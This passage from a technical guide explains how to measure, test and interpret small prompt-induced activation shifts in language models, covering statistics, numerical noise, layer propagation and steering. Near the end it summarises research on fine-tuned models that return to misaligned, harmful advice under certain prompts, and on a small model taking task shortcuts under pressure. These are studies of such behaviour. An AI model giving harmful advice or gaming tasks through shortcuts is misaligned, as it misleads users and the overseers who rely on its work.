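where $T_b$ is the mean after the $b$-th round of flips. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real data as one possible arrangement, so $p$ can never be zero. With 10,000 rounds, the smallest possible value is about 0.0001, which is what Nadaf obtained for the contrast above. The true p-value could be much smaller. In the running example, $p$ would be roughly 0.0002.

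The confidence interval should use the same units. A cluster bootstrap draws 100 questions at random with replacement, takes the mean of their differences, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of those means. Each time a question is drawn, all of its paraphrases and answers are included.

This interval accounts only for the choice of questions. To measure how much the shift changes with another wording of the cautious prompt or different texts used to compute the caution direction, the researcher has to vary those separately.

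### Correct for searching over layers and features

If the prompt has no effect, a single planned test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing 150 features at each of 32 layers takes 4,800 tests, which would produce about 240 false positives on average. Correlation between neighbouring layers doesn't change that average, but it makes the false positives cluster, which can look like a convincing pattern.

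The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 4,800 tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00001. The shift in the running example ($t = 4$) has a p-value near 0.0001. That is strong evidence if the researcher chose the layer, tokens and direction in advance, but it would fail the correction if the researcher found it by running all 4,800 tests.

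The Holm method, which Nadaf uses, is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/4{,}800$, the next with $0.05/4{,}799$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Nadaf also sensibly suggests counting together the tests from which one could have picked the best result. A hypothesis fixed beforehand doesn't need correcting for unrelated tests elsewhere in the study.

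Sign-flip tests need at least 96,000 rounds here, because with 10,000 no p-value can fall below 0.0001, and the threshold is about 0.00001. Another option is to flip the signs of whole questions, across all layers and features at once, and record the largest $t$ in each round. An observed $t$ is then significant only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for the correlation between tests, so it is usually less strict than Bonferroni.

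Checking that a result has the same sign in both halves of the data is a much weaker safeguard. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this check when screening a dataset of preferred and rejected answers for features that differ between the two. It ranks many combinations of feature group and topic by effect size and keeps those whose sign agrees across the halves. This removes unstable results, but few of the false positives that are already significant in the full data. The signs disagree only if the difference between the two halves' means is larger in absolute value than their sum, and a significant result already has a large sum. About 97.5% of chance results that are significant at the 5% level would pass, or 234 of the 240.

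Searching in one half of the data and testing in the other works far better. Of 240 chance findings from the first half, about 12 would be significant in the second, and only about 6 of those would have the same sign in both halves. In addition to their split-half check, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset and measured how its answers changed. Their predictions across feature groups matched the changes closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9, which is better evidence than any significance test on the original data.

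### Use an equivalence test to claim that nothing moved

A non-significant result can mean that there is no shift or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers can distinguish these with an equivalence test, for which they decide in advance what range of shifts is too small to matter. They can claim that there is no meaningful shift only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range.

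Suppose an unrelated control prompt produces an average direct shift of 0.02 units, with the same spread of 0.5, and the researcher treats any shift within ±0.1 as negligible. With 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12. The shift is not significant, but the interval extends above 0.1, so the researcher can't conclude that the control's effect is negligible. With 400 questions, the same average and spread would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, which is entirely within ±0.1 and would support that conclusion.

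The choice of unit also affects equivalence tests. In one of Nadaf's, the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, inside a band of ±0.4. But the test treated 195 responses to 75 prompts as independent. If responses to the same prompt were almost identical, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, from −0.48 to 0.28, and would extend outside the band. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and makes only the weaker claim that the test found no effect.

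### Measure the numerical noise floor

Even with the same tokens and prompt, a model's activations can differ between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as a source of variation between runs and notes that rounding errors are larger in 16-bit formats than in 32-bit arithmetic.

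The order of additions changes because a graphics processor handles inputs in batches and splits up its sums according to batch size. Systems that serve many users group requests as they arrive. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the same request can therefore land in batches of different sizes and get slightly different numbers each time.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Changing only the batch size, among 4, 8 and 16, gave these median differences at the last prompt token, as a share of the activation's length:

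| Number format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | Numerical overflow |
| float32 | Almost always identical | Almost always identical | 0.00005% |

The factor of about 8 between the two 16-bit formats matches their difference in precision, since float16 has three more bits than bfloat16 for the digits of a number and $2^3 = 8$. Converting saved bfloat16 activations to float32 wouldn't help, because the rounding has already happened.

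These differences matter when the shift is small. For an activation of length 300, a 1% difference is 3 units, or 15 times the running example's direct shift. Most of this difference lies in other directions. If it were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, only 0.05 units would lie along the caution direction. But Khatri found that the noise tends to be larger along the directions in which activations vary most. If the caution direction carried 1% of the noise's squared length, the noise along it would be 0.3 units per question.

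Random noise of this kind averages out over questions, so it wouldn't create a mean shift, but it would make the shift look less consistent. If rounding alone produced a spread of 0.3 units, removing it would reduce the total spread from 0.5 to $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$ units. This would raise $d_z$ from 0.4 to 0.5 and the sign consistency from 66% to 69%.

A noise component that pushed every question the same way would be more serious. Khatri found no sign of one. Differences didn't accumulate as the batch size grew, and when classifiers trained on the activations changed their verdict, they did so about equally often in each direction. The comparison of batch sizes wouldn't rule out a small offset common to all inputs, however, so it is worth checking directly:

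1. Run the neutral condition on all 100 inputs.
2. Run it again with a different batch size and the inputs in a different order.
3. Subtract one set of projections from the other, as if they were two conditions.

The mean of these differences should be close to zero, and their spread is the noise floor. Repeating exactly the same run can miss some of this noise, because software settings that make a model deterministic can remove the variation at a fixed batch size but leave the noise that appears when the batch changes. For the main experiment, the researcher should use float32 if the model fits in memory, and otherwise use the same batch sizes for both prompts.

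If the noise floor is 0.3 units, a shift of 0.01 units on one question has no meaningful sign, so it helps to report how many questions shifted up, down or by less than the noise floor.

Rounding has larger effects when a model generates its own text. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and that by the 20th token the generated text had diverged for a quarter of them. Classifiers reading the activations at the 20th token produced different results for 12.9% of the inputs whose text had diverged, compared with 0.15% of those whose tokens matched. A researcher who doesn't hold the text fixed could mistake some of this divergence for an effect of the prompt.

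### Look for inputs that move the other way

Steering can also move some inputs the wrong way even when its average effect is positive, and how often this happens depends heavily on the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* covers 36 behaviours, each with its own dataset. Each vector was computed from 250 training questions and tested on 500 others.

The study compared seven ways of prompting the model when building the vectors, and all seven gave a positive average effect. About a third of all questions moved in the opposite direction, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. If effects within a dataset are normally distributed, 3% corresponds to a $d_z$ of 1.9, a third to 0.43, and 50% to zero. The typical steering effect was therefore about as consistent as the running example's direct shift.

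These reversals are unlikely to be measurement noise. The study measured each effect as a change in logits, which are computed without sampling, so rounding could flip the sign of only very small effects. Since the vector was the same for every question, the differences came from how the later layers responded to it.

Datasets had fewer reversals when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun measured this overlap with the discriminability index, which is essentially Cohen's d between the two sets of activations. Braun concludes that a single constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along one direction. This is plausible, but a dataset that mixes several loosely related behaviours could produce the same pattern.

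In the running example, about 34 of the 100 questions moved away from caution. The researcher can check whether those questions really respond differently by repeating the measurement with a reworded cautious prompt. If the reversals had nothing to do with the questions, about 12 questions would move away from caution both times, since $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$. If 25 did, the prompt would really have the opposite effect on some kinds of question, and the average shift of 0.2 would not describe either those questions or the rest well.

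## Trace the shift to the output

In the running example, the cautious prompt shifts the layer-16 activations by an average of 0.2 units when the model reads a fixed neutral answer. That shift must pass through the remaining layers before it can change the probability of any token, and each layer may shrink it, amplify it or change its direction. When the model writes its own answer, the shift can also spread from one token to the next.

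### Follow the shift through the layers

Most current models normalise the residual stream before each computation. In the layer equations of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), attention and the MLP each read a normalised copy of the activation. A common form of normalisation rescales the activation to a standard length. Leaving aside the learned weights that usually follow, a small shift $\delta$ changes the normalised copy by about

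$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert h \rVert}\Big(\delta - (\delta \cdot \hat h)\,\hat h\Big),$$

where $\hat h$ is the activation divided by its length and $n$ is the number of dimensions. The subtraction removes any part of the shift that only makes the activation longer or shorter. The division means that a given shift counts for less when the activation is long. A 3-unit shift at right angles to an activation of length 300 changes the next layer's input by 1%. If the activation has grown to 600 a few layers later and the shift has not, the change is only 0.5%.

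*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two kinds of disturbance, both 5.0 units long. One rotates the activation, and the other changes only its length. By the final layer, the disturbance from rotation had grown to 123.8 units and the one from changing length to 38.9. Some of the growth may reflect longer activations near the output, but that would not explain the gap between the two. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in the output, where rotating one component of the residual stream disrupted the model's predictions far more than shrinking it did.

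Attention and the MLP respond to the changed input by changing what they add. If this response is a vector $r$, the shift becomes $\delta + r$, and its squared length is

$$\lVert \delta + r \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot r .$$

Suppose $\delta$ has length 1 and $r$ has length 0.5. The shift halves if $r$ points opposite to $\delta$ and grows to 1.5 if $r$ points the same way. If $r$ is at right angles to $\delta$, the shift grows to 1.12 and turns by 27 degrees. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses the same expression to explain how a disturbance can persist and eventually grow, even though normalisation keeps the input to every layer bounded.

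*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. A shift that enters after the middle may therefore reach the output with fewer changes, although a layer that adds little overall could still respond strongly to one direction.

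In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. They measured the shift each vector caused at every later layer, and took the cosine between the shift at each token and the average shift over the dataset. In Qwen, this cosine was at least 0.8 at the next layer. It then fell gradually, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the output. The pattern was similar in Llama, with the lowest values in the middle layers.

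These cosines measure how well the shifts at different tokens agree, not how much of the injected vector survives. The lower value also indicates weaker agreement than it may seem to. If the tokens' deviations from the average are unrelated, the shifts at two tokens have a cosine of about $0.8^2 = 0.64$ at the next layer, and only $0.3^2 = 0.09$ at the low point. A steering vector that is identical at every token can therefore produce shifts that are only loosely aligned a few layers later.

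The propagated shifts were nearly orthogonal to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues had trained for those later layers. But by the final layer of Qwen, the average shifts from almost all injection layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. The exception was the vector injected at the last layer, which had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. Most of the vectors therefore pushed the output in a similar direction, despite starting in different ones.

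### Expect plateaus at small sizes

A shift can also have almost no effect on the upper layers. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations at layer 2, small pushes barely moved the activations near the output, but beyond some size the response rose steeply. They call the flat part of the response an activation plateau.

They then tested whether the width of the plateau depends on the direction. For two directions scaled to be equally effective on their own, they modelled the response to a combined push of $x$ along one and $y$ along the other as a function of

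$$|x|^p + |y|^p .$$

If $p = 2$, only the total size of the push matters. If $p$ is larger, a push along one direction leaves the plateau sooner than an even mixture of the same size. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of contrastive directions, such as wealth and gender, had an average $p$ of 2.42, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for a stricter control that averaged differences between randomly paired texts. Contrastive directions also had values above 2 in five other models.

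The difference is reliable but small. With $p = 2.42$, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2 - 1/2.42} \approx 1.06$ times as long as a push along one direction to leave the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models correct small errors while staying responsive to meaningful features. They acknowledge that plateaus might instead reflect a more general robustness that models learn in training.

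Training seems to create this robustness. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found no stable regions in models with random weights, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. A small, consistent shift may therefore stay within one region on most inputs and cross a boundary on a few. The plateaus are strongest when many layers separate the shift from the measurement. They may be less pronounced in the running example, because a shift at layer 16 has fewer layers after it than one at layer 2.

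### Follow the shift from token to token

Attention gives a shift a second route to the output. Suppose an attention head reads from earlier tokens with weights $w_j$, which sum to 1, and $\delta_j$ is the shift in its normalised input at token $j$. If the weights themselves don't change, the shift in the head's output is

$$A \sum_j w_j\, \delta_j ,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix. With 100 equally weighted tokens, a shift at only one of them contributes 1% of $A\delta$. If every token has the same shift, the contribution is the full $A\delta$, whatever the weights are. This is one reason why a small shift at every token can do more than a larger shift at a single token.

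A steering vector can also act through the text the model writes, sometimes through a single word. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". When they removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. Their vector one layer earlier also acted through the final layer's MLP, and it kept more than half of its gain when it bypassed attention.

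Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, studied this kind of feedback in Llama-3.1-70B. They built a direction from the difference between the activations in highly repetitive texts and those in the least repetitive ones, and followed the projection $x_n$ from one token to the next. They describe its course as

$$x_{n+1} \approx a + b\,x_n - c\,x_n^3 + \kappa\,x_{n-1} + \eta_n .$$

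Here $b$ is the share of the projection that carries over to the next token, $\kappa$ is the influence of the token before that, $a$ is a constant tendency, the cubic term limits growth, and $\eta_n$ is noise.

To see what $b$ does, set $c$ and $\kappa$ to zero and add a constant push $\varepsilon$ at every token. The resulting shift settles at

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-b}, \qquad 0 \le b < 1 .$$

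With $b = 0.8$, a push of 0.2 units would produce a shift that settles at 1.0 unit, the total shift in the running example. With $b = 0.2$, the shift would settle at 0.25. The cubic term matters little for small shifts, and Johnson and colleagues' data don't clearly support including it. Straight and curved maps of the current projection predicted the next one about equally well, while adding the previous projection improved predictions by 1.1% to 8.0%.

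They then steered the model along this direction and along four directions at right angles to it, using several strengths and three sampling temperatures. Across 36 combinations, the change in repetition correlated at 0.842 with the later change in $x_n$, but at only 0.199 with the immediate change. At a temperature of 1, the strongest positive steering along the repetition direction raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 0.255 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.433).

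Part of the gap between the two correlations comes from the experiment's design. A push at right angles to the direction barely changes the projection at first, so the immediate shift could hardly predict the push's later effect. The later projection also reflects the text the model has written by then, and Johnson and colleagues chose the direction because it tracks repetition. The correlation of 0.842 therefore doesn't show that the later shift caused the repetition, but the result is a good reason not to judge an intervention by its projection at the moment of injection.

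Feedback through the text can also work against a shift. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began with standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on. Of 4,877 steered responses, 3.8% contained a restart that improved the answer. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart.

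The off-topic text seems to trigger most of these corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. After a correction, the new on-topic text accounted for roughly half of the improvement in quality, and the rest is unexplained. Most responses never recovered this way, but those that did show that the effect of constant steering doesn't always grow.

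Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering applies the vector to the first $k$ positions and then switches it off, which is one way to separate the initial push from its after-effects. Any effect on later tokens must then come from the activations stored for the steered tokens or from the text the model has already written.

### Replace a prompt with its activation

If a prompt acted mainly through one activation, copying that activation into a run without the prompt would give much the same answer. Xu (2026) tried this in *As X, Do Y* with role prompts such as "As a doctor, review this plan" in Gemma-2-2B. For each of 24 combinations of persona and task, Xu replaced the persona with "a thoughtful person", then overwrote the activation at the last prompt token in layer 14.

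Xu measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The comparison covered the first ten tokens of the answer the model had written under the full persona prompt.

| Intervention on the prompt without the persona | Median KL from the full persona prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
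| Cached activation, predicted from separate persona and task effects | 2.84 |
| The actual activation from the full persona prompt | 2.64 |
| Cached activations at seven layers | 3.04 |

The cached activation closed only 7% of the gap, and even the correct one closed only 13%. Adding more layers didn't help. This is probably because later tokens attend to the whole prompt, and Xu had changed only the activations at its last token. When the model generated its third word, the stored activations for "a thoughtful person" were still there.

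The reverse test gave a consistent result. Xu kept the persona in the prompt but subtracted its effect from the activation at the last prompt token. Words typical of the persona appeared in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 without the subtraction and 1 when the prompt had no persona. A shift at the last prompt token can therefore measure well what a prompt does at that point but carry very little of its effect on a longer answer.

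### Predict success from the first few tokens

An early shift can still help predict how steering will turn out. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept was missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer made sense). Overall success rates ranged from 11% to 23% across models and steering methods.

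Fan and colleagues let the steered model write the first few tokens, then ran the same tokens through the model without steering. The difference between the two sets of activations is therefore a direct shift. They summarised the shift's size and direction and how it developed over six tokens and several layers, and trained a classifier to predict the label of the full answer.

With difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.8 for concepts in the training data and 0.7 for new ones. Macro-F1 averages accuracy-like scores for the three outcomes and is 1 for perfect predictions. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the classifier's total feature importance. Features for the shift's direction mattered more than those for its size.

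The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of oversteered answers, but it labelled 20% to 37% of successful ones as understeered. It was therefore weakest at separating understeered answers from successful ones, the distinction that matters most for small shifts. Its inputs also included the steering strength and the length of the vector, which could account for some of its accuracy. When Fan and colleagues removed these inputs and tested the classifier on another steering method, it still had some predictive power.

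These results are compatible with the weak correlation that Johnson and colleagues found for the immediate shift. Johnson's group used one projection at one moment, whereas Fan and colleagues used many measurements from several layers after the model had begun to respond. Early activations seem to contain a good deal of information about the outcome, but a single projection at the injection site may miss it.

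### Convert the shift to logits and probabilities

Suppose a shift raises one word's logit by $\beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the word's starting probability is $p$, the softmax gives a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}, \qquad p' - p \approx \beta\,p\,(1-p) \ \text{ for small } \beta .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero when the word is almost certain or almost impossible. The same change in logits can therefore have very different effects on probability.

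In the running example, if each unit along the caution direction raises the logit of a warning word by 0.25, the direct shift of 0.2 units adds $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ logits. This would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.5125, or a probability of 0.020 to 0.021. The prompt also changes the activations in other directions, which may add to this effect or cancel it.

Both changes would be hard to see in sampled text. For 80% power, a researcher would need about 25,000 answers per prompt to detect a change from 0.50 to 0.5125, and over 300,000 to detect a change from 0.020 to 0.021. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem. Greedy decoding can hide the change completely, because adding 0.05 to a word's logit changes which word is chosen only if that logit was already within 0.05 of the highest.

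Small changes at each token can add up over an answer, but the total effect may still be small. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.2% chance of starting a warning, an answer has a 33.0% chance of containing one. Adding 0.05 logits at every token raises this to 34.4%. The effect would become much larger only if the first cautious words made later ones more likely.

### Read the dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows the behaviour at a series of steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues derive one from their account of steering as prior belief and prompt examples as evidence. With $\alpha$ as the steering strength and $N$ as the number of examples, the log-odds of an answer that fits the concept are

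$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\alpha + b + \gamma\,N^{1-\kappa} .$$

The constant $b$ is the model's starting tendency, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, $\gamma$ scales the evidence, and $\kappa$ makes each further example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues fit all four to the model's average answers.

The log-odds change steadily, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve and can change quickly near 50%. Suppose $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. With no examples, steering at a strength of 0.25 raises the probability from 1.8% to 2.9%. With 16 examples, the evidence balances the starting tendency, and the same steering raises the probability from 50% to 62%.

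Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to answer in line with the concept:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\kappa)} .$$

With the same values, $N^*$ falls from 16 examples without steering to about 12 at a strength of 0.25. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions and up to 128 examples, the predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. As the number of examples grew, the behaviour changed slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. Steering made the rapid change happen with fewer or more examples.

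This is good evidence for steep changes, but they don't require a sudden switch inside the model, because a constant effect on the log-odds produces the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues report that the effect was approximately linear between steering strengths of −1 and 1 and tapered off further out. This seems to conflict with activation plateaus, where a small push has almost no effect at first. However, the two experiments used different layers, inputs and measures, and a flat stretch close to zero could also be too narrow to show up between the steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues tried.

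At high strengths, a word can become more likely and then less likely again, even when each logit changes at a constant rate. If steering raises the logit of word $k$ by $m_k$ per unit, its probability follows

$$\frac{d \ln p_k}{d\alpha} = m_k - \sum_j p_j\,m_j .$$

A word's probability rises as long as its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose a neutral word starts at 90%, "However" at 9% and "Warning" at 1%, and their logits rise by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of strength. "However" rises to 32% at a strength of 2.25, but falls to 6% by a strength of 5 because "Warning" has reached 94%.

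*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most words follow this pattern in a simplified model, and reports the same pattern in experiments on eleven language models. The probability that a full answer expressed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The paper also warns that counting concepts in sampled answers can make a curve look flat at low strengths, because the relevant words are becoming more probable but are still too rare to appear.

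Normalisation also limits the curve, because it removes the effect of the activation's length. As the strength grows, the steering vector dominates the activation, so the output depends almost entirely on the vector rather than the prompt. At strengths near zero, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the general loss in prediction quality grows with the square of the strength. Reducing the strength tenfold therefore reduces this loss about a hundredfold, but reduces the intended effect on the log-odds only tenfold if that effect is linear.

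### Measure close to the size of the shift

Researchers often steer strongly because the effect is easier to see, then assume that a small shift has a proportionally small effect. The table shows how this assumption can fail even if every unit adds exactly 0.25 logits. The strong steering is 16 units, which adds 4 logits, and the small shift is 0.2 units, which adds 0.05 logits.

| Starting probability | After 16 units | Proportional estimate for 0.2 units | Actual change for 0.2 units |
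|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.982 | +0.0060 | +0.0125 |
| 0.020 | 0.527 | +0.0063 | +0.0010 |

The two estimates are almost the same, but one is half the true change and the other is six times too large. In the first row, strong steering has pushed the probability close to its ceiling, so most of the 16 units add little to it. In the second row, the probability starts near zero and rises fastest later.

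Working in logits removes this error but not others. If the small shift lies on a plateau, an estimate of its effect from strong steering will be too high. If normalisation has levelled off the response to strong steering, the estimate will be too low. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. In the example with "However" and "Warning", a small push makes "However" more likely, but steering at a strength of 5 makes it less likely. When the model writes freely, strong steering also changes the text, which then affects later activations in ways that a small shift may not.

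Summaries of a dose-response curve have similar weaknesses. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, the dose needed for a given effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can have. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that a slope over a fixed range or a success rate at one strength can't separate potency from efficacy. It cites an earlier comparison of steering in chats and in tool-using agents that calculated every ratio at a single steering strength. That comparison produced no ratio for three model families because the scores had hit a ceiling or floor.

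The same steering coefficient can push harder at one layer than at another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of the push is the coefficient multiplied by the typical activation length at that layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, this length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so a given coefficient pushed 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and steering there made the text incoherent.

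For the running example, the researcher should steer by amounts close to the measured shift, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 unit, in both directions and over fixed text. Larger strengths can then show where the curve bends. The slope for a word's logit $z$, measured relative to another word's, is

$$\frac{z(+\alpha) - z(-\alpha)}{2\alpha} .$$

This cancels any effect that is the same in both directions, such as general damage from the disturbance. The calculation needs float32 for the logits as well as the activations. In bfloat16, a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, so a true change of 0.05 would show up as either 0 or 0.125.

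## Test whether the shift drives behaviour

A steering slope measures the effect of moving activations along a direction, but it doesn't explain why a prompt changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the cautious prompt in the running example raises the logit of a warning word by 0.5 at a fixed point in the neutral answers. The direct shift, which adds about 0.05 logits, would account for a tenth of that, and the prompt's other effects on the activations would account for the rest. The shift along the caution direction could then be mostly a side effect.

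Four tests help to find out how much the shift matters.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate | Compares the shift with the behaviour across prompts or inputs | The shift predicts the behaviour |
| Inject | Adds a vector of the observed size under the neutral prompt | The direction can change the behaviour |
| Remove | Takes the shift away under the cautious prompt | The model relies on the shift |
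| Amplify | Adds a multiple of the shift and reads the resulting text | What sort of content the shift carries |

### Correlate the shift with behaviour

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports a strong correlation between hidden-state similarity and the re-elicitation of misaligned behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models then gave broadly misaligned answers 1.2% of the time. Restoring the malicious prompt raised the rate to 48.1%, and some less direct prompts also raised it.

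The researchers measured how similar the activations for each of many prompts were to the average over the training examples, and compared this with the rate of misaligned answers to a separate set of questions. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted the rate less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were higher for activations (0.90 and 0.92) but weakly negative for text similarity (−0.24 and −0.19).

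The activations therefore contained useful information that a comparison of wording missed. But a prompt could change the activations and the behaviour independently, and the paper describes its results as correlational.

Correlating across inputs has a further problem, because the inputs themselves differ. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled. The direction worked on new prompts, with the settled version having the higher projection in 91% of 756 validation pairs and in 81% of the 324 pairs used to study risky choices.

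Across individual prompts, the projection seemed to predict those choices. Wagers, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the projection. But after Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount at stake and other features of the prompt, the increase fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within pairs, the difference in projection correlated at only 0.072 with the difference in wagers and 0.001 with the difference in risk ratings. If all 324 pairs gave usable answers, the 95% interval for the wager correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, so the shift would explain at most about 3% of the variation in wager differences.

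The running example has the same problem. A question about household cleaners lies further along the caution direction than one about Peru, and probably gets more warnings under either prompt. Projections and warnings would then correlate even if the shift had no effect on behaviour. The researcher should instead correlate each question's shift, $\Delta_i$, with the change in behaviour on that question.

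A weak correlation between these differences doesn't show that the shift is inert. Measurement noise reduces it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where the reliability is the share of the variance in $\Delta_i$ that isn't noise. With a noise floor of 0.3 units and a total spread of 0.5, the reliability is $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$, and a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. Noise in the behavioural measure would lower it again. There is also a more basic difficulty for consistent shifts. If every question shifted by exactly 0.2 units, there would be no variation to correlate with anything, even if the shift caused the whole change in behaviour.

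The length of a shift is a poor substitute for its projection here too. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) looked in much smaller models for structure similar to the valence and arousal dimensions (how pleasant and how intense an emotion is) that Anthropic reported in Claude's activations. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B coding tasks with impossible constraints, then responded to its first attempt with a follow-up message in one of eight framings. Compared with a calm follow-up, an urgent one moved the activations furthest, by 41 units, but only 3 of 20 answers showed signs of a shortcut. A "pressure" message, which said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, moved them least, by 24 units, but 11 of 20 answers showed such signs. Across the seven other framings, the correlation between distance and shortcuts was about −0.3, though seven points are far too few to estimate it well. Usman measured the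 activations at the last token of each response, so the distances partly reflect how the responses ended.

### Inject a vector of the observed size

To test whether a shift can cause the behaviour, the researcher adds it to a run that would otherwise lack it. The size of the added shift matters, as an experiment in *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Qwen3-4B moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable gust of wind carried it to a reward or a punishment. In some runs, an announcement a few moves earlier stated where the model would land. This gave the model information about the outcome without changing it.

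Announcing bad news changed about 41% of the model's moves before the wind arrived, and announcing good news changed about 24%. Bad news also shifted the activations by about 3.4 units along a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Li, Chen and colleagues then added multiples of this shift to the activations in runs without an announcement.

| Size of the injected vector | Actions changed | Actions changed by random vectors |
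|---|---|---|
| Observed size | 3.8% | At most 1% |
| Three times | About 21% | |
| Six times | About 50% | 3–4% |

At six times the observed size, the vector changed more actions than the announcement did. A researcher who had tested only that strength might have concluded that the direction accounts for the announcement's whole effect. At the observed size, the vector changed less than a tenth as many actions as it did at six times that size. Tripling the size multiplied the effect by more than five, so scaling down proportionally from the strong vector would have given an estimate more than twice the actual effect.

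Injecting the vector changed 3.8% of actions, still clearly above the level for random vectors. However, this figure includes every change of action, whether or not it resembles what the model does after bad news. Injecting the vector with the opposite sign changed nearly as many actions, 3.3%. The result shows that the model is sensitive to this direction, but a researcher would also need to check that the two signs push the actions in opposite ways.

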